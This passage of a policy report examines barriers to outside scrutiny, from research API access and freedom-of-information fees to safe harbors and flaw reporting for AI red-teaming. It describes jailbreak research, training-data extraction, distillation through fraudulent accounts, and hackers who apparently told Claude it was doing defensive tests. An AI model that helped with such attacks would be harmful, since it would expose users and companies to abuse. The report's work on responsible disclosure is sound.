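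The library has some advantages over CrowdTangle. Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* (2024) reported that the library included view counts, comments and short videos, and Meta said it covered more accounts. But it restricted exports, and users could no longer track how a post performed over time. Researchers who wanted to query it with their own software needed approval from an ethics board, signatures from their institution and proof of technical skill. Some waited a month or more for an answer.

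The library also leaves out accounts with too few followers. Meta has since loosened that rule, but *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) warns that excluding even a few small accounts could distort research on young people, fringe groups and regional politics.

In 2020 the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose used CrowdTangle data to publish a daily list of the Facebook links that drew the most engagement. Right-wing commentators often dominated the list, which embarrassed Facebook's executives. Meta's Nick Clegg argued that CrowdTangle was misleading because it couldn't measure how many people saw a post. The criticism is fair, since a post can draw thousands of comments without reaching a very wide audience. The library that replaced CrowdTangle does count views, but Fabio Giglietto, who helped Roose build the list, said nobody could produce the list with it.

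### Ireland introduces a fee

Ireland's experience is easier to interpret, because the government charged for some requests and not others, then abolished the charge 11 years later. From 7 July 2003, people could still request records about themselves for free, but any other request cost €15. Asking the agency to reconsider a refusal cost another €75, and appealing to the Information Commissioner cost a further €150, so pursuing one request to the end cost €240.

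The commissioner, Emily O'Reilly, collected figures from 37 public bodies. Her *Review of the Operation of the Freedom of Information (Amendment) Act 2003* (2004) reported these changes for the main types of requester.

| Requester | Fall in requests, first quarter of 2003 to first quarter of 2004 |
|---|---|
| Journalists | 83% |
| Members of parliament | 74% |
| Businesses | 53% |
| Others, including individuals and local groups | 44% |

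These figures overstate the effect, because many people rushed to file requests in early 2003, before the rules changed. Comparing the final three months of 2003 with the same months a year earlier avoids most of that surge, and still shows a two-thirds drop in non-personal requests. Journalists' requests to government departments fell from 92 a month in 2002 to 28 a month in early 2004. Requests from members of parliament had returned to roughly their 2002 level by then.

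A general loss of interest can't explain this, since requests for personal records held steady when O'Reilly excluded the surge. But the fee wasn't the only change, as parliament had also widened the exemptions for cabinet papers and internal advice in April 2003. O'Reilly found no sign that officials were using those exemptions more, though some requesters may have expected them to and given up.

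A €15 fee could deter even a newspaper, because reporters often send requests without knowing what the records contain. A reporter who gets one story from 20 requests would pay €300 for it, before any appeals. Requesters also appealed less often, asking agencies to reconsider 13.5% of decisions in 2002 but only 7% in early 2004. In 50 appeals to O'Reilly's office that involved both personal and other records, the requester dropped the other records, presumably to avoid the €150 charge.

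### Ireland removes the fee

Ireland abolished the €15 fee in October 2014. The totals below come from two reports by the Office of the Information Commissioner, *Information Commissioner Annual Report 2013* (2014) and *Information Commissioner Annual Report 2016*. The figures for journalists are estimates based on their rounded share of all requests.

| Requests | 2013 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
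| All | 18,985 | 30,417 | +60% |
| Personal | 14,909 | 18,118 | +22% |
| Non-personal | 3,980 | 12,031 | +202% |
| From journalists | about 1,900 | about 6,700 | about +250% |

Non-personal requests tripled, while personal requests, which had always been free, grew much less. A&L Goodbody's *Information Commissioner publishes Annual Report for 2014* explains that the 2014 law also covered more public bodies. Some of the growth therefore came from requests to agencies that had been exempt. But requests to local authorities, which the old law already covered, rose by 147% between 2014 and 2016. The fee had probably held down requests for more than a decade.

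The total number of requests doesn't show the lasting drop among journalists. Total requests fell from about 18,400 in 2003 to 12,600 in 2004, according to The Irish Times' *Sharp fall in use of information Act*, but by 2013 they were back above their 2003 level with the fee still in place. Journalists made over 3,000 requests in 2001, The Irish Times' *Fees blamed for fall in use of FoI Act by media* reported, but only about 1,900 in 2013.

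The increase after 2014 has lasted. Requests in 2025 were 65% above their level when the law changed, according to the Office of the Information Commissioner's *2025 saw further increases in use of Freedom of Information*. Agencies struggled to keep up at first, so removing the fee replaced some of the expense with delay. Their backlog grew by 12% in 2016, and in 24% of the appeals that the commissioner accepted that year, the agency had missed the deadlines for both the original decision and the internal review.

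### Small fees in Canada

O'Reilly reported that freedom of information requests in Ontario fell by over 20% after the province introduced a fee worth about €3 in 1996, along with charges for appeals. Requests took about six years to recover.

British Columbia began charging C$10 for each access request to each ministry after a change in the law in November 2021. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for BC's *Access application fee six-month review* (2023) examined the fee. Media requests fell 62%, from 756 in 2021 to 286 in the latest fiscal year, according to The Tyee (2024). The Tyee (2025) reported that the province was meeting its deadlines 81% of the time, down from 85% in 2020–21. The province had hoped that fewer requests would mean faster answers.

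### Who drops out

These counts don't separate students from professors or small newsrooms from large ones, so the evidence on who drops out is incomplete. In British Columbia, both the number of requests and the number of different media applicants fell, according to the province's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner, so some journalists seem to have stopped asking altogether.

In Ireland, businesses cut back less than journalists did. The government also offered poorer people a discount, reducing the €15 fee to €10 for anyone with a medical card. About a third of the population had one, but in the second half of 2003 the agencies that kept figures reduced the fee for only eight of 631 requests. O'Reilly suspected that few people knew about the discount. Cardholders may also have made few such requests.

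Technical requirements can exclude people too. CrowdTangle had required no programming, but Lena Frischlich, a researcher in Denmark who tested the Meta Content Library early on, said that a humanities scholar might have to hire a data scientist to apply for full access.

There are individual cases of lost research in poorer countries, but no counts. Brazilian researchers were building *The Interfaces Twitter Elections Dataset* from posts about the 2022 presidential election. A cap of 60 million tweets a month slowed them, and they hadn't finished when their free access ended in July 2023. A team with a larger grant might have paid to finish, but at $5,000 per million tweets, few universities anywhere could have afforded it.

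### Was the lost work worth having?

Losing a study matters less if it was unlikely to find anything useful. The Irish officials who proposed the fee had complained of "serial" requesters, and in June 2004 the finance minister told the Irish parliament that his changes were "worthwhile and correct" (Oireachtas, 2004). Staff who handled requests noticed fewer trivial ones and fewer "trawls", which are broad searches made in the hope of finding something. O'Reilly accepted that some requests were badly thought out, but she didn't believe that the fee had simply removed 2,000 vexatious requests a year from the 37 bodies.

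Irish agencies granted a larger share of requests in full after the fee, but this is poor evidence that the fee filtered out weaker requests. Non-personal requests had fallen, so personal requests, which agencies grant more often, made up more of the total.

Some of the lost Twitter research was probably dispensable. Researchers had studied the site more than its popularity justified, partly because its data was free. One academic, whose lab was building tools to study TikTok, told Research Professional News that he was in some ways happy to see people move away from Twitter. After 33,306 studies of Twitter data, researchers may well learn less from another than from an early study of a neglected platform.

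Charging for access is a crude way to select the best research, because it ignores a study's value to everyone except the person paying. A company that sells market research can pass the cost of tweets on to its clients, but a group studying hate speech usually can't. A broad search through the data will probably find nothing, but it may be the only way to find a problem that nobody suspected. No study seems to have compared the quality of the lost work with that of the work that survived, so it is unclear whether research critical of the companies suffered most. Fear of lawsuits would deter that research more than other work, since a company has little reason to sue people who praise it.

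### What carries over to AI models

The fall in Twitter research probably overstates how much API prices reduce simple testing of AI models. One month on X's middle plan cost as much as running the $112 test of GPT-6.2 Astra 44 times. The Twitter comparison fits long agent tests better. Looking for a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs could cost up to $74,000, more than the study with 11 million tweets. But outsiders could never run such tests for free, so the missing studies wouldn't show up as a fall in the number of papers.

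The Twitter and CrowdTangle cases better show what happens when an AI company withdraws something researchers rely on, as OpenAI did when it closed fine-tuning to new users. Some researchers will redesign their studies, as the vaccine team did. Others will switch to open-weight models, but studying those can't reveal a fault specific to Claude. Making access harder may therefore leave some models under-examined even while total research grows.

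The Irish results apply most directly to records requests about government AI, where the law is similar and the fees can be far higher than €15. They apply less well to APIs, because $15 buys almost 700 short questions to Astra and the researcher sees each answer within seconds. Still, they suggest that a small obstacle can have a large effect when people face it repeatedly and most attempts produce nothing useful. Applications for free credits may have a similar effect, particularly on a student who has to wait three months for a decision on a speculative idea.

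Researchers could test this for AI by counting the studies that fine-tuned OpenAI's models before and after the company closed the service to new users, and comparing them with studies that fine-tuned open-weight models over the same period. The comparison would help separate the effect of losing access from a general change of interest in fine-tuning. As with Twitter, the papers would take a year or two to appear, and the first count would probably be wrong.

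## When is the friction justified?

Friction is justified when it prevents a harm or covers a cost, and nothing less burdensome for outsiders would work as well. Companies and public bodies can often show that the harm or cost is real, but they have more trouble showing that nothing less burdensome would work, and usually no one requires them to.

### What companies stand to lose

An outsider can learn a company's secrets by querying its model. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and others, who inferred details of models' internal structure from the word probabilities that APIs returned. For two of OpenAI's older models, the attack cost less than $20. Companies therefore have a good reason to hide these probabilities from the public, even though that makes silent updates harder to detect. But they could still show the probabilities to auditors who have signed an agreement.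 Charnock and colleagues recommend this kind of structured access, in which evaluators use some internal tools through an API without receiving the model itself.

Confidentiality agreements work less well for what evaluators remember from one company when they work with its rival. The best reply to this concern is that a company's own researchers know far more and also change employers. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids most noncompete agreements. Evaluators therefore add a little to a risk of leaks that the companies already accept.

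Distillation, training one model on another's answers, is a larger commercial threat. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If the accusation is true, the companies got some of the benefit of Anthropic's research for little more than the API fees, and the models they trained may lack Claude's safeguards. But that averages only about 670 exchanges per account. A cap strict enough to stop the average account would also stop the 5,000-query test priced earlier, so it makes more sense to look for accounts that act together.

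Outsiders can also extract training data. In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities spent about $200 on ChatGPT queries and recovered more than 10,000 passages that the model had memorised, some with real people's contact details. A criminal could have done the same, but a ban on the technique would have deterred the researchers more than a criminal. OpenAI needed to know about the flaw, and the researchers gave it 90 days' notice before they published.

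It is reasonable to check evaluators' identities before giving them a version of a model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues worry that a malicious evaluator could use such a version to plan a cyberattack, and some attackers already pose as legitimate testers. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a cybersecurity firm. A contract clause that threatens legal action is a poor substitute for identity checks, because a student who publishes under their own name has much more to fear from it than a hacker abroad using a false name.

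Supervising outsiders also takes engineers' time, and a long evaluation can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms, so that the two sides don't negotiate from scratch, and having one employee coordinate the work. Lack of time justifies friction more for a start-up with 20 employees than for OpenAI.

User privacy is a strong objection only when researchers want to read other people's conversations. Even then, summary figures can answer some questions about real use. A study cited in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) classified about 1% of requests to Google's Gemini as seeking help with government interaction. Readers can learn this without seeing anyone's conversation, though they have to trust the classification.

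### What records cost public bodies

US federal agencies spent about $661 million on freedom of information work in the 2025 fiscal year and recovered 0.38% of it in fees, according to the US Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). That comes to about $400 of spending and $1.50 of fees for each request they processed, so taxpayers pay for nearly all of this work. The averages are a poor guide to the cost of requests for AI records, since Homeland Security alone received 60% of all requests, many of them from people seeking immigration files.

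Much of the work of processing records requests protects people who never chose to appear in a government file. Privacy accounted for 61% of the exemptions that federal agencies cited. *Artificial intelligence and the new era of government transparency* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece by Michael Reitz of the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, criticizes a Georgia school district for trying to charge a journalist nearly $3,000 for 80,000 pages. Reitz argues that such fees discourage requests, and this one may well have done so. But staff had apparently spent 113 hours removing the names of children and librarians, at about 12 pages a minute, so the fee works out to less than $27 an hour.

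A few requests take up much of the staff time. The City of Albuquerque's *Out of state requests consume disproportionate staff time* reports that requests the city couldn't attribute to anyone in the United States made up about 10% of the total but took nearly a fifth of staff hours. Many of the time-consuming requests were for video, which staff have to review by hand.

Few such requests are abusive in the legal sense. *A Request Too Far* (Cuillier, Kimball and colleagues, 2025) puts vexatious requests at 3% of the total in British central government and 0.16% in local government. Yet the British records officers surveyed for the paper considered 22% of requests unduly burdensome, on average. Some officers may have exaggerated, and the law makes it hard to prove that a request is vexatious. A request can also be both a heavy burden and well worth answering, as the one for Virginia's camera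 logs was.

Agencies have their best case for charging when the requester is a business. SmartProcure and Pursuit, two companies that turn public records into sales leads, each send about 180,000 requests a year, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026). A clerk for a Vermont town of 660 people has to answer SmartProcure's requests. The law professor Margaret Kwoka estimates that agencies recover less than 5% of what commercial requests cost them. Agencies could charge these companies more for a service they profit from without raising fees for reporters or defendants.

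### Requests written with AI

The number of AI-written requests has grown quickly at some offices. According to Newsroom America, Cuillier concluded that at least 29% of requests to the Department of Education in July 2026 were at least partly AI-written, up from almost none before 2025. Chautauqua County in New York blamed AI when its law department asked for another paralegal, at a cost of $105,982 (Observer Today, *County says AI creating overload of FOIL requests*, 2026). In Britain, about 12% of people polled by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information, said they had made a request because a chatbot prompted them to (Miller, 2026, in *Freedom of Information in the news*).

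Other estimates are lower. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026) describes a survey of 193 federal records staff between January and March. In the survey, 46% said they had received AI-generated requests and half didn't know. Among those who had, 58% estimated that AI generated 10% or less of the requests they received. They were mostly guessing from odd wording or from requests that arrived seconds apart, and ordinary scripts and letter generators have produced both for years.

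AI also can't explain most of the growth in federal requests. They rose by 79% between the 2021 and 2024 fiscal years, when hardly anyone was using AI to write them, if the Department of Education is typical. In 2025 requests rose by another 14% while the number of staff handling them fell by 14%, and the backlog grew by 27%. An agency that lost 14% of its records staff would have fallen behind even if requests had stayed level.

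Schmitz and colleagues found 84 surges in demand for government services, in 11 countries, that officials or other credible sources attributed to AI, though the researchers don't claim that AI caused the surges. They warn that fees and similar barriers are the quickest response but often make services less equal. Australia's government has already considered bringing back fees for information requests because of AI.

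The British information regulator, the ICO, doesn't think AI requires new barriers. Its *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that AI-written requests can be long, repetitive and full of invented case law, but tells agencies that these requests are still generally valid. It adds that agencies can already ask for clarification, refuse requests that exceed the cost limit and reject repeated ones. These rules depend on how much trouble a request causes, so they don't penalise someone who used a chatbot to write a short, clear letter. Indiana goes further by letting agencies deny requests they suspect of data scraping, although a newsroom that sends the same letter to two dozen police departments could easily look like a scraper.

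### Five tests

These disputes tend to turn on the same few questions:

1. Does the charge track the real cost? An agency can time itself redacting 100 log entries and multiply.
2. Do like requests get like answers? If they don't, the body should be able to point to a difference in the work or the risk.
3. Would a cheaper safeguard protect as much? "Cheaper" here means cheaper for the outsider, though the cost to the body matters too.
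4. Is there a deadline and an appeal? Without a deadline, a body can refuse by never answering.
5. Who decides, and do they gain from delay?

The third question matters most, because a barrier can be honestly explained, consistently applied and properly priced and still be unnecessary. The fifth helps outsiders decide how much proof to demand on the other four. It can't settle whether the friction is justified, because a body with an interest in delay may still be right.

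An ordinary rate limit is well justified. A company's chips can process only so much text at once, and without limits one customer could slow the service for everyone. OpenAI publishes its limits and raises them automatically as customers spend more. It also loses sales when customers have to wait, so it has little reason to delay them.

Anthropic's cap of $500 a month for its first standard tier is harder to defend, because it limits spending rather than speed. The cap reduces the damage from a stolen key or credit card, but a researcher who has proved their identity could set their own cap and wouldn't have to split the agent test across two months. Charnock and colleagues also point out that limits that suit ordinary customers may keep an auditor's test too small to give a statistically significant result.

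Whether an evaluator's confidentiality clause is reasonable depends mostly on its wording. A clause that covers a model's architecture protects information a rival could use, while one that covers everything non-public also covers evidence that a safeguard failed. A fixed penalty, such as the $1 million in Pickett, is harder to justify because it would be the same for a leak that did no damage.

A company could instead list its secrets before the evaluation starts and let a neutral expert settle any disagreement about later additions. The restrictions could also expire, because the details of a flaw need to stay secret only until the company has had a fair chance to fix it. Few rivals will care how a company trained a model it has since retired.

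Appeals are the weakest point. The expert in Anderson could have asked a judge to relax the earlier protective order, but an evaluator invited by a company has nobody to appeal to. The company usually decides what is secret, and it benefits if bad news comes out after a product launch rather than before. That is why control over publication was so contentious in the 2026 negotiations, and why a company's claim that something is secret shouldn't be final.

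A fee for redaction can pass the first test because redaction takes real work, but only if the estimate of hours is sound. The Kentucky Attorney General's *26-ORD-277* (2026) concerns a local government that refused a request for correspondence about a police chief's memo, calling it too burdensome. It had found 6,955 emails and said each would take three to five minutes to review, or 348 to 580 hours in all. The staff in Georgia took about five seconds a page to review school records. Police emails probably need more thought, but the gap is wide enough that the agency should have to time a sample.

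Nearly two dozen Virginia agencies gave quotes ranging from nothing to $73,000, and they can't all pass the second test without a better explanation than they have given. On the third test, deleting a column of names takes less work than checking every row. Software may soon handle the harder cases. Homeland Security already uses AI to help with redaction, and Reitz thinks AI could process requests for pennies. Dent (2026), in *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*, warns that AI might lead agencies to withhold even more. An agency could test this by giving the software and its staff the same 500 pages, then counting the names each missed and the passages each removed needlessly.

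Deadlines vary by state. Wisconsin has no fixed deadline, and its courts ask only whether a delay was reasonable given the request, the agency's resources and its good faith, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2026). Requesters therefore can't easily tell when a delay becomes unlawful. The agency that estimates the fee is also often the one the records might embarrass. Even if the clerk who redacts the records has nothing to hide, the police chief who decides how many clerks to hire may have something to hide.

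### Does it matter whether anyone intended it?

A barrier deters outsiders equally whether it is accidental, tolerated or deliberate. The rule given at the start for when an outsider goes ahead doesn't depend on the motives of whoever created the barrier.

Some obstacles described in the federal survey are hard to classify as accidental or deliberate. One employee's office had received no requests since February 2025 because the agency had laid off the team that handled intake. That could have been an oversight or the purpose of the layoffs. Another office had asked for more resources several times in three years without success, and now tells requesters to expect a 12-month wait. Somebody senior knows about that delay and has accepted it. Clear evidence of design is rarer, though the Axon manager's statement that the company wanted to spare its customers "disclosure headaches" comes close.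 Schmitz and colleagues cite research finding that some governments deliberately keep burdens that reduce the use of public services.

Intent matters more when choosing a remedy. An organization that created a barrier by accident may remove it once someone points it out, and one that merely tolerates a barrier may need money or a deadline. But an official who wants to keep outsiders away will look for another barrier if the legislature caps access fees. Rules about results, such as a duty to publish response times, are harder to get around than rules about one kind of barrier.

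Outsiders can look for signs that friction is deliberate by comparing how an institution handles welcome and unwelcome questions. If a city releases records of its awards in a week and records of its complaints in a year, and both take similar work, the delay is probably deliberate. A similar test for AI companies would be whether they suspend critics more often than other users who send the same prompts, but only the companies have the data to check this.

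### Can friction improve scrutiny?

The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that a nuisance such as a queue can direct a benefit to the people who value it most, because others won't bother. A small obstacle to scrutinizing AI systems could likewise screen out careless or malicious work and leave more time for the rest.

Some requests and reports are worth screening out. One federal office had to spend staff time on a request that contained only the word "hello". The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many of them AI-written. Fewer than one in 20 reports in 2025 had identified a real security flaw, so anyone who had found a serious one had to compete with many poor reports for the maintainers' attention.

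But the people who can get past an obstacle aren't necessarily the ones with the best questions. A $15 fee is a much bigger obstacle for a student than for a company with $25 million of investment. A quick check that the sender is human works better, at least in theory. Someone making one request would barely notice a ten-second check, while NationGraph, a data company that claims to send about 10,000 requests a day, would need almost 28 hours of labour a day to complete them all. In practice, though, the company might have an AI agent do the checks.

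When a requester may be acting in bad faith, it helps if someone other than the agency decides whether to restrict them. Connecticut lets its freedom of information commission ban a vexatious requester for up to a year. Agencies have filed a few dozen petitions, and the commission's staff have pursued only a few, according to Cuillier and colleagues. Tennessee instead lets agencies ask a court for an injunction, and nearly a dozen states have recently passed or discussed laws that let agencies take requesters to court, Brechner News' *Bills* reports. A judge is also independent of the agency, but even an innocent requester may have to pay a lawyer.

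In the British survey, more records staff supported publishing more records before anyone asks (87%) than supported fees for requests (61%). The charity mySociety argues in *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* that publishing requests together with the answers, as its website WhatDoTheyKnow does, saves others from asking again. Staff in the American survey most often succeeded with frustrating requests by talking to requesters about what they really wanted, which improves a careless request without turning the person away.

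To show that friction improves scrutiny, its defenders would need evidence that the remaining work is better, not just that there are fewer requests or studies. An agency could randomly require half of its requesters to complete a more detailed form, then compare how many useful records each group obtained per hour of staff time. OpenAI could similarly give research credits to a random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. Independent experts could then rate their studies alongside those of accepted applicants, without knowing which group each study came from. If the rejected applicants did equally good work, the application process would be depriving the public of research without improving its quality.

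## Would safe harbors and shared reporting rules remove the legal risk?

Safe harbors could remove most of the risk that an AI company will sue a researcher for testing its model, and some of the risk that it will close the researcher's account. But a company can make promises only about its own conduct. None of the leading AI developers appears to have adopted the full safe harbor proposal.

### Two promises and the duties that come with them

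Longpre and colleagues, whose 2024 paper recorded the account suspensions described earlier, also drafted wording for companies to adopt. Under their legal safe harbor, a company would make four promises to good-faith researchers who follow its rules:

- It won't bring a claim under section 1201 for getting around technical locks.
- It will treat the research as "authorized" under the CFAA.
- It will waive any terms of service that forbid the research.
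- If someone else sues, it will make known that the researcher acted in good faith.

A company would struggle to argue that a jailbreak was hacking if it had authorized jailbreaks in advance, or that the jailbreak breached contract terms it had waived.

The technical safe harbor has softer wording. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise good-faith researchers, offer them an appeal and reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended. It would also promise not to limit research because the results might hurt its interests. Researchers need both safe harbors because a company that had promised not to sue could still end a study by closing the researcher's account.

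In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed and report flaws promptly. They would avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. If they came across someone's private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies. They would keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. With a 90-day period, a student who reported a jailbreak on 1 March could publish on 30 May, even if the company hadn't fixed it.

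### Who decides what counts as good faith

Longpre and colleagues' most important condition is that the company shouldn't be the only judge of good faith. A company has much more reason to deny protection to someone whose finding could drive away a large customer than to someone who reports a routine bug. If the decision is the company's alone, its promise is least reliable for the researchers who most need protection.

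The paper suggests two ways to involve third parties in managing researchers' accounts. In the first, universities, non-profits or the National AI Research Resource would approve researchers in advance. Each organisation would have its own API keys, so the AI company could trace misuse to the organisation responsible. Meta has used a similar arrangement, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary for research on its social media data.

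The second option is review after a suspension. Researchers would start work without asking permission, and could appeal if the company suspended them. The company would publish its criteria and the outcomes, and ideally independent reviewers would decide the appeals.

Advance approval makes an interruption less likely, but it requires another application. As Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, a company could choose only a few friendly partners. A university that has to answer for misuse may also turn down its riskier projects. Appeals suit journalists without a university affiliation, but they stay locked out until someone rules on the appeal.

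In a lawsuit, a court would ultimately decide whether the researcher had followed the rules. In a later version of the proposal, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel ask companies not to take legal action if there is no evidence that the researcher broke the rules. That wording is better for researchers because the company would need evidence of a breach and couldn't just declare itself dissatisfied.

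### Where AI flaws differ from software flaws

The proposal copies coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a standard practice in computer security. In this practice, a researcher reports a flaw privately, the company fixes it, and the researcher then publishes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) contrasts this with AI policy, which has relied on periodic audits and lacks a structured way to report problems that users find after release.

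Giving a company ninety days to fix a flaw before publishing it works well when a programmer can change a few lines of code and confirm that the attack fails. Jailbreaks are harder to fix, because a company may block one wording and leave many others that work. When OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in 2023, it excluded problems with what its models say because fixing them often takes "substantial research and a broader approach", SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. Ninety days may therefore pass without a fix, and the researcher must then choose between exposing users to a known attack and leaving them unaware of a problem that could last for years.

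Security rules are also written for flaws that one demonstration can prove. Under Anthropic's bounty rules, researchers must not exploit a vulnerability beyond what they need to prove it exists. That limit is sensible for someone who has found a way into other people's accounts, but a researcher who thinks a chatbot gives women worse medical advice has to collect hundreds of bad answers to show it. A company that applied the security rule to model behaviour could call that excessive.

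Many AI flaws also affect several companies, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. A researcher who tells only OpenAI and publishes after 90 days may give attackers a method that works against Claude and Gemini.

Biased or harmful answers can hurt people without an attacker, so protections written for security research, such as the Justice Department's 2022 policy on prosecutions, may not cover research into them. HackerOne asked the department how that policy applies to AI before writing its own framework, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

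### What the companies promise now

In July 2023, many leading AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. The table draws on *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) for Meta, Cohere and Google's legal promise, and on newer documents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The details of Google's bounty come from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

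| Company | What it invites or allows | Jailbreaks | Legal promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, main bounty (May 2026) | Reports of faults in its infrastructure and code | Excluded, with a separate address for reports | No legal action if Anthropic alone decides that the researcher acted in good faith |
| OpenAI, safety bounty (March 2026) | Reports of hijacked agents, leaked company information and ways to evade account bans | Excluded, except in private campaigns | None in the announcement |
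| Google, AI bounty (October 2025) | Reports of attacks that alter accounts, leak data or steal model parameters | Excluded, but users can report them inside the product | Covers security research |
| Meta (2025) | Reports of security flaws | Not protected | Covers security research, at Meta's sole discretion |
| Cohere (2025) | Stress tests and adversarial attacks, with proper disclosure | Allowed as adversarial attacks | No explicit promise |

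The bounties largely exclude the research that the 2024 proposal was meant to protect. Google says a reward programme isn't the right format for problems with a model's content. That is a fair reason not to pay for jailbreaks, which people can produce in large numbers, but it doesn't justify withholding a promise not to sue, which costs Google nothing per report.

OpenAI's rules offer rewards for AI flaws that resemble software bugs. Outside its listed categories, OpenAI may pay for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A researcher can earn a reward for finding a way around an account ban, but probably not for finding that ChatGPT gives slightly worse advice to older people, because no single repair would fix that. OpenAI's separate bounty for biological risks covers jailbreaks, but researchers must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure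 agreement.

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) and its main bounty both leave out adversarial testing of models, but the company has narrower bounties that cover some of it. After the 2024 paper appeared, Anthropic created a bounty for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as biological weapons. Its *Voluntary Commitments* also lists a bounty for finding weaknesses in its classifiers, the filters that screen Claude's inputs and outputs. A researcher has to check which programme covers a test before starting it.

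Anthropic's confidentiality rule is also stricter than the 2024 proposal. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, but in its bounty rules it asks them to tell nobody about a vulnerability until they have its written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for its reply. Even if Anthropic always confirms quickly, a researcher planning a conference paper would still prefer a fixed limit such as 90 days.

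Other technology companies make firmer promises. GitHub, which hosts software code, says it won't take civil or criminal action over "accidental or good faith violations" of its bounty policy. Someone who breaks a rule by mistake could rely on that more confidently than on a promise that leaves the decision to the company's "sole determination".

### HackerOne's standard wording

In January, HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which any of its customers can adopt instead of writing their own. Its commitments closely follow the 2024 legal safe harbor. Adopters agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action against it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and support researchers if others sue them.

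HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a guide for its customers, says an organisation shouldn't be the sole judge of good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to established research practice. A company also can't remove the protection retroactively. But the guide names no arbitrator, so two sides that interpret established practice differently might still end up in court.

HackerOne's framework covers tests of model behaviour, including attempts to get around safeguards, but adopting it doesn't change which systems a company's programme includes. A company could display the HackerOne badge while inviting tests of its website but not its model, so researchers would also have to check the programme's list of systems.

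No major AI developer is publicly known to have adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. HackerOne's announcement named Anthropic as a customer, which is easy to misread as Anthropic endorsing the framework. The AI safe harbor field was blank in the May 2026 record of Anthropic's programme, which gives researchers no commitment to rely on but doesn't prove that Anthropic refused.

Adoption of HackerOne's AI safe harbor may stay low because companies have to opt in. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programmes, but many programmes still lack it. An unofficial count in pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), part of the documentation for an AI security-testing tool, found it on 171 of 590 programmes. If HackerOne made the AI version the default too, a company that didn't want it would at least have to ask for its removal.

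Companies have a selfish reason to adopt safe harbors. Some privacy laws distinguish authorized from unauthorized access, so clearly authorizing a researcher's test may help a company argue that the test wasn't a data breach it had to report.

### One report for every affected company

A researcher with full legal protection still has to work out whom to tell about a flaw. In March 2025, Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors proposed a shared system in which researchers would fill in a standard flaw report, companies would run flaw bounties that covered safety as well as security, and a Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected.

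The standard report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and list the policies it violated. For harmful answers, it would also state how often relevant prompts produced them. Reporting this rate would suit AI better than OpenAI's rule for hijacked agents, which excludes attacks that work less than half the time. An attack that works once in 50 attempts is still dangerous if the attacker can try it on 10,000 people.

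By mid-2026 the team had built the first part and begun the third. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and released an open-source reporting tool. The tool's form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and hides questions that don't apply. The person reporting then chooses which developers, public bodies and incident databases receive the report.

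This could save a lot of work. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more. At the $30 an hour used earlier for the doctoral student, an eight-hour day costs $240, more than twice the price of the short test of GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic adds to that work because, under its policy, it asks researchers to send a separate report to each affected company.

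When it launched in July, the tool was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Anthropic and Google had advised on its design, but that did not commit them to act on the reports it sent them.

Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center, which has long handled software vulnerabilities, most resembles the proposed coordination centre. According to the university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to CERT's reporting system. CERT's experts can review a report, alert the affected companies and publish a notice about the flaw. This should work well for an attack that steals data through an AI agent, but it is less clear what a cybersecurity team would do with evidence that five chatbots underrate job applicants with foreign names.

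The US government hasn't filled that gap. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, points out that the June executive order behind the White House testing framework created a clearinghouse for software flaws but no process for disclosing flaws that AI models find.

Sharing reports can also create a legal problem. A researcher who sends CERT details of a flaw in Claude has disclosed it to a third party, which Anthropic's bounty rules forbid until Anthropic gives written confirmation. The rules let researchers report similar flaws in other companies' services, but don't explicitly let them send one report to everyone. Anthropic might not object, and the rule probably doesn't apply to jailbreaks, which the programme excludes. A one-sentence companywide promise to accept coordinated reports would settle the matter.

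### What a company's promise can't do

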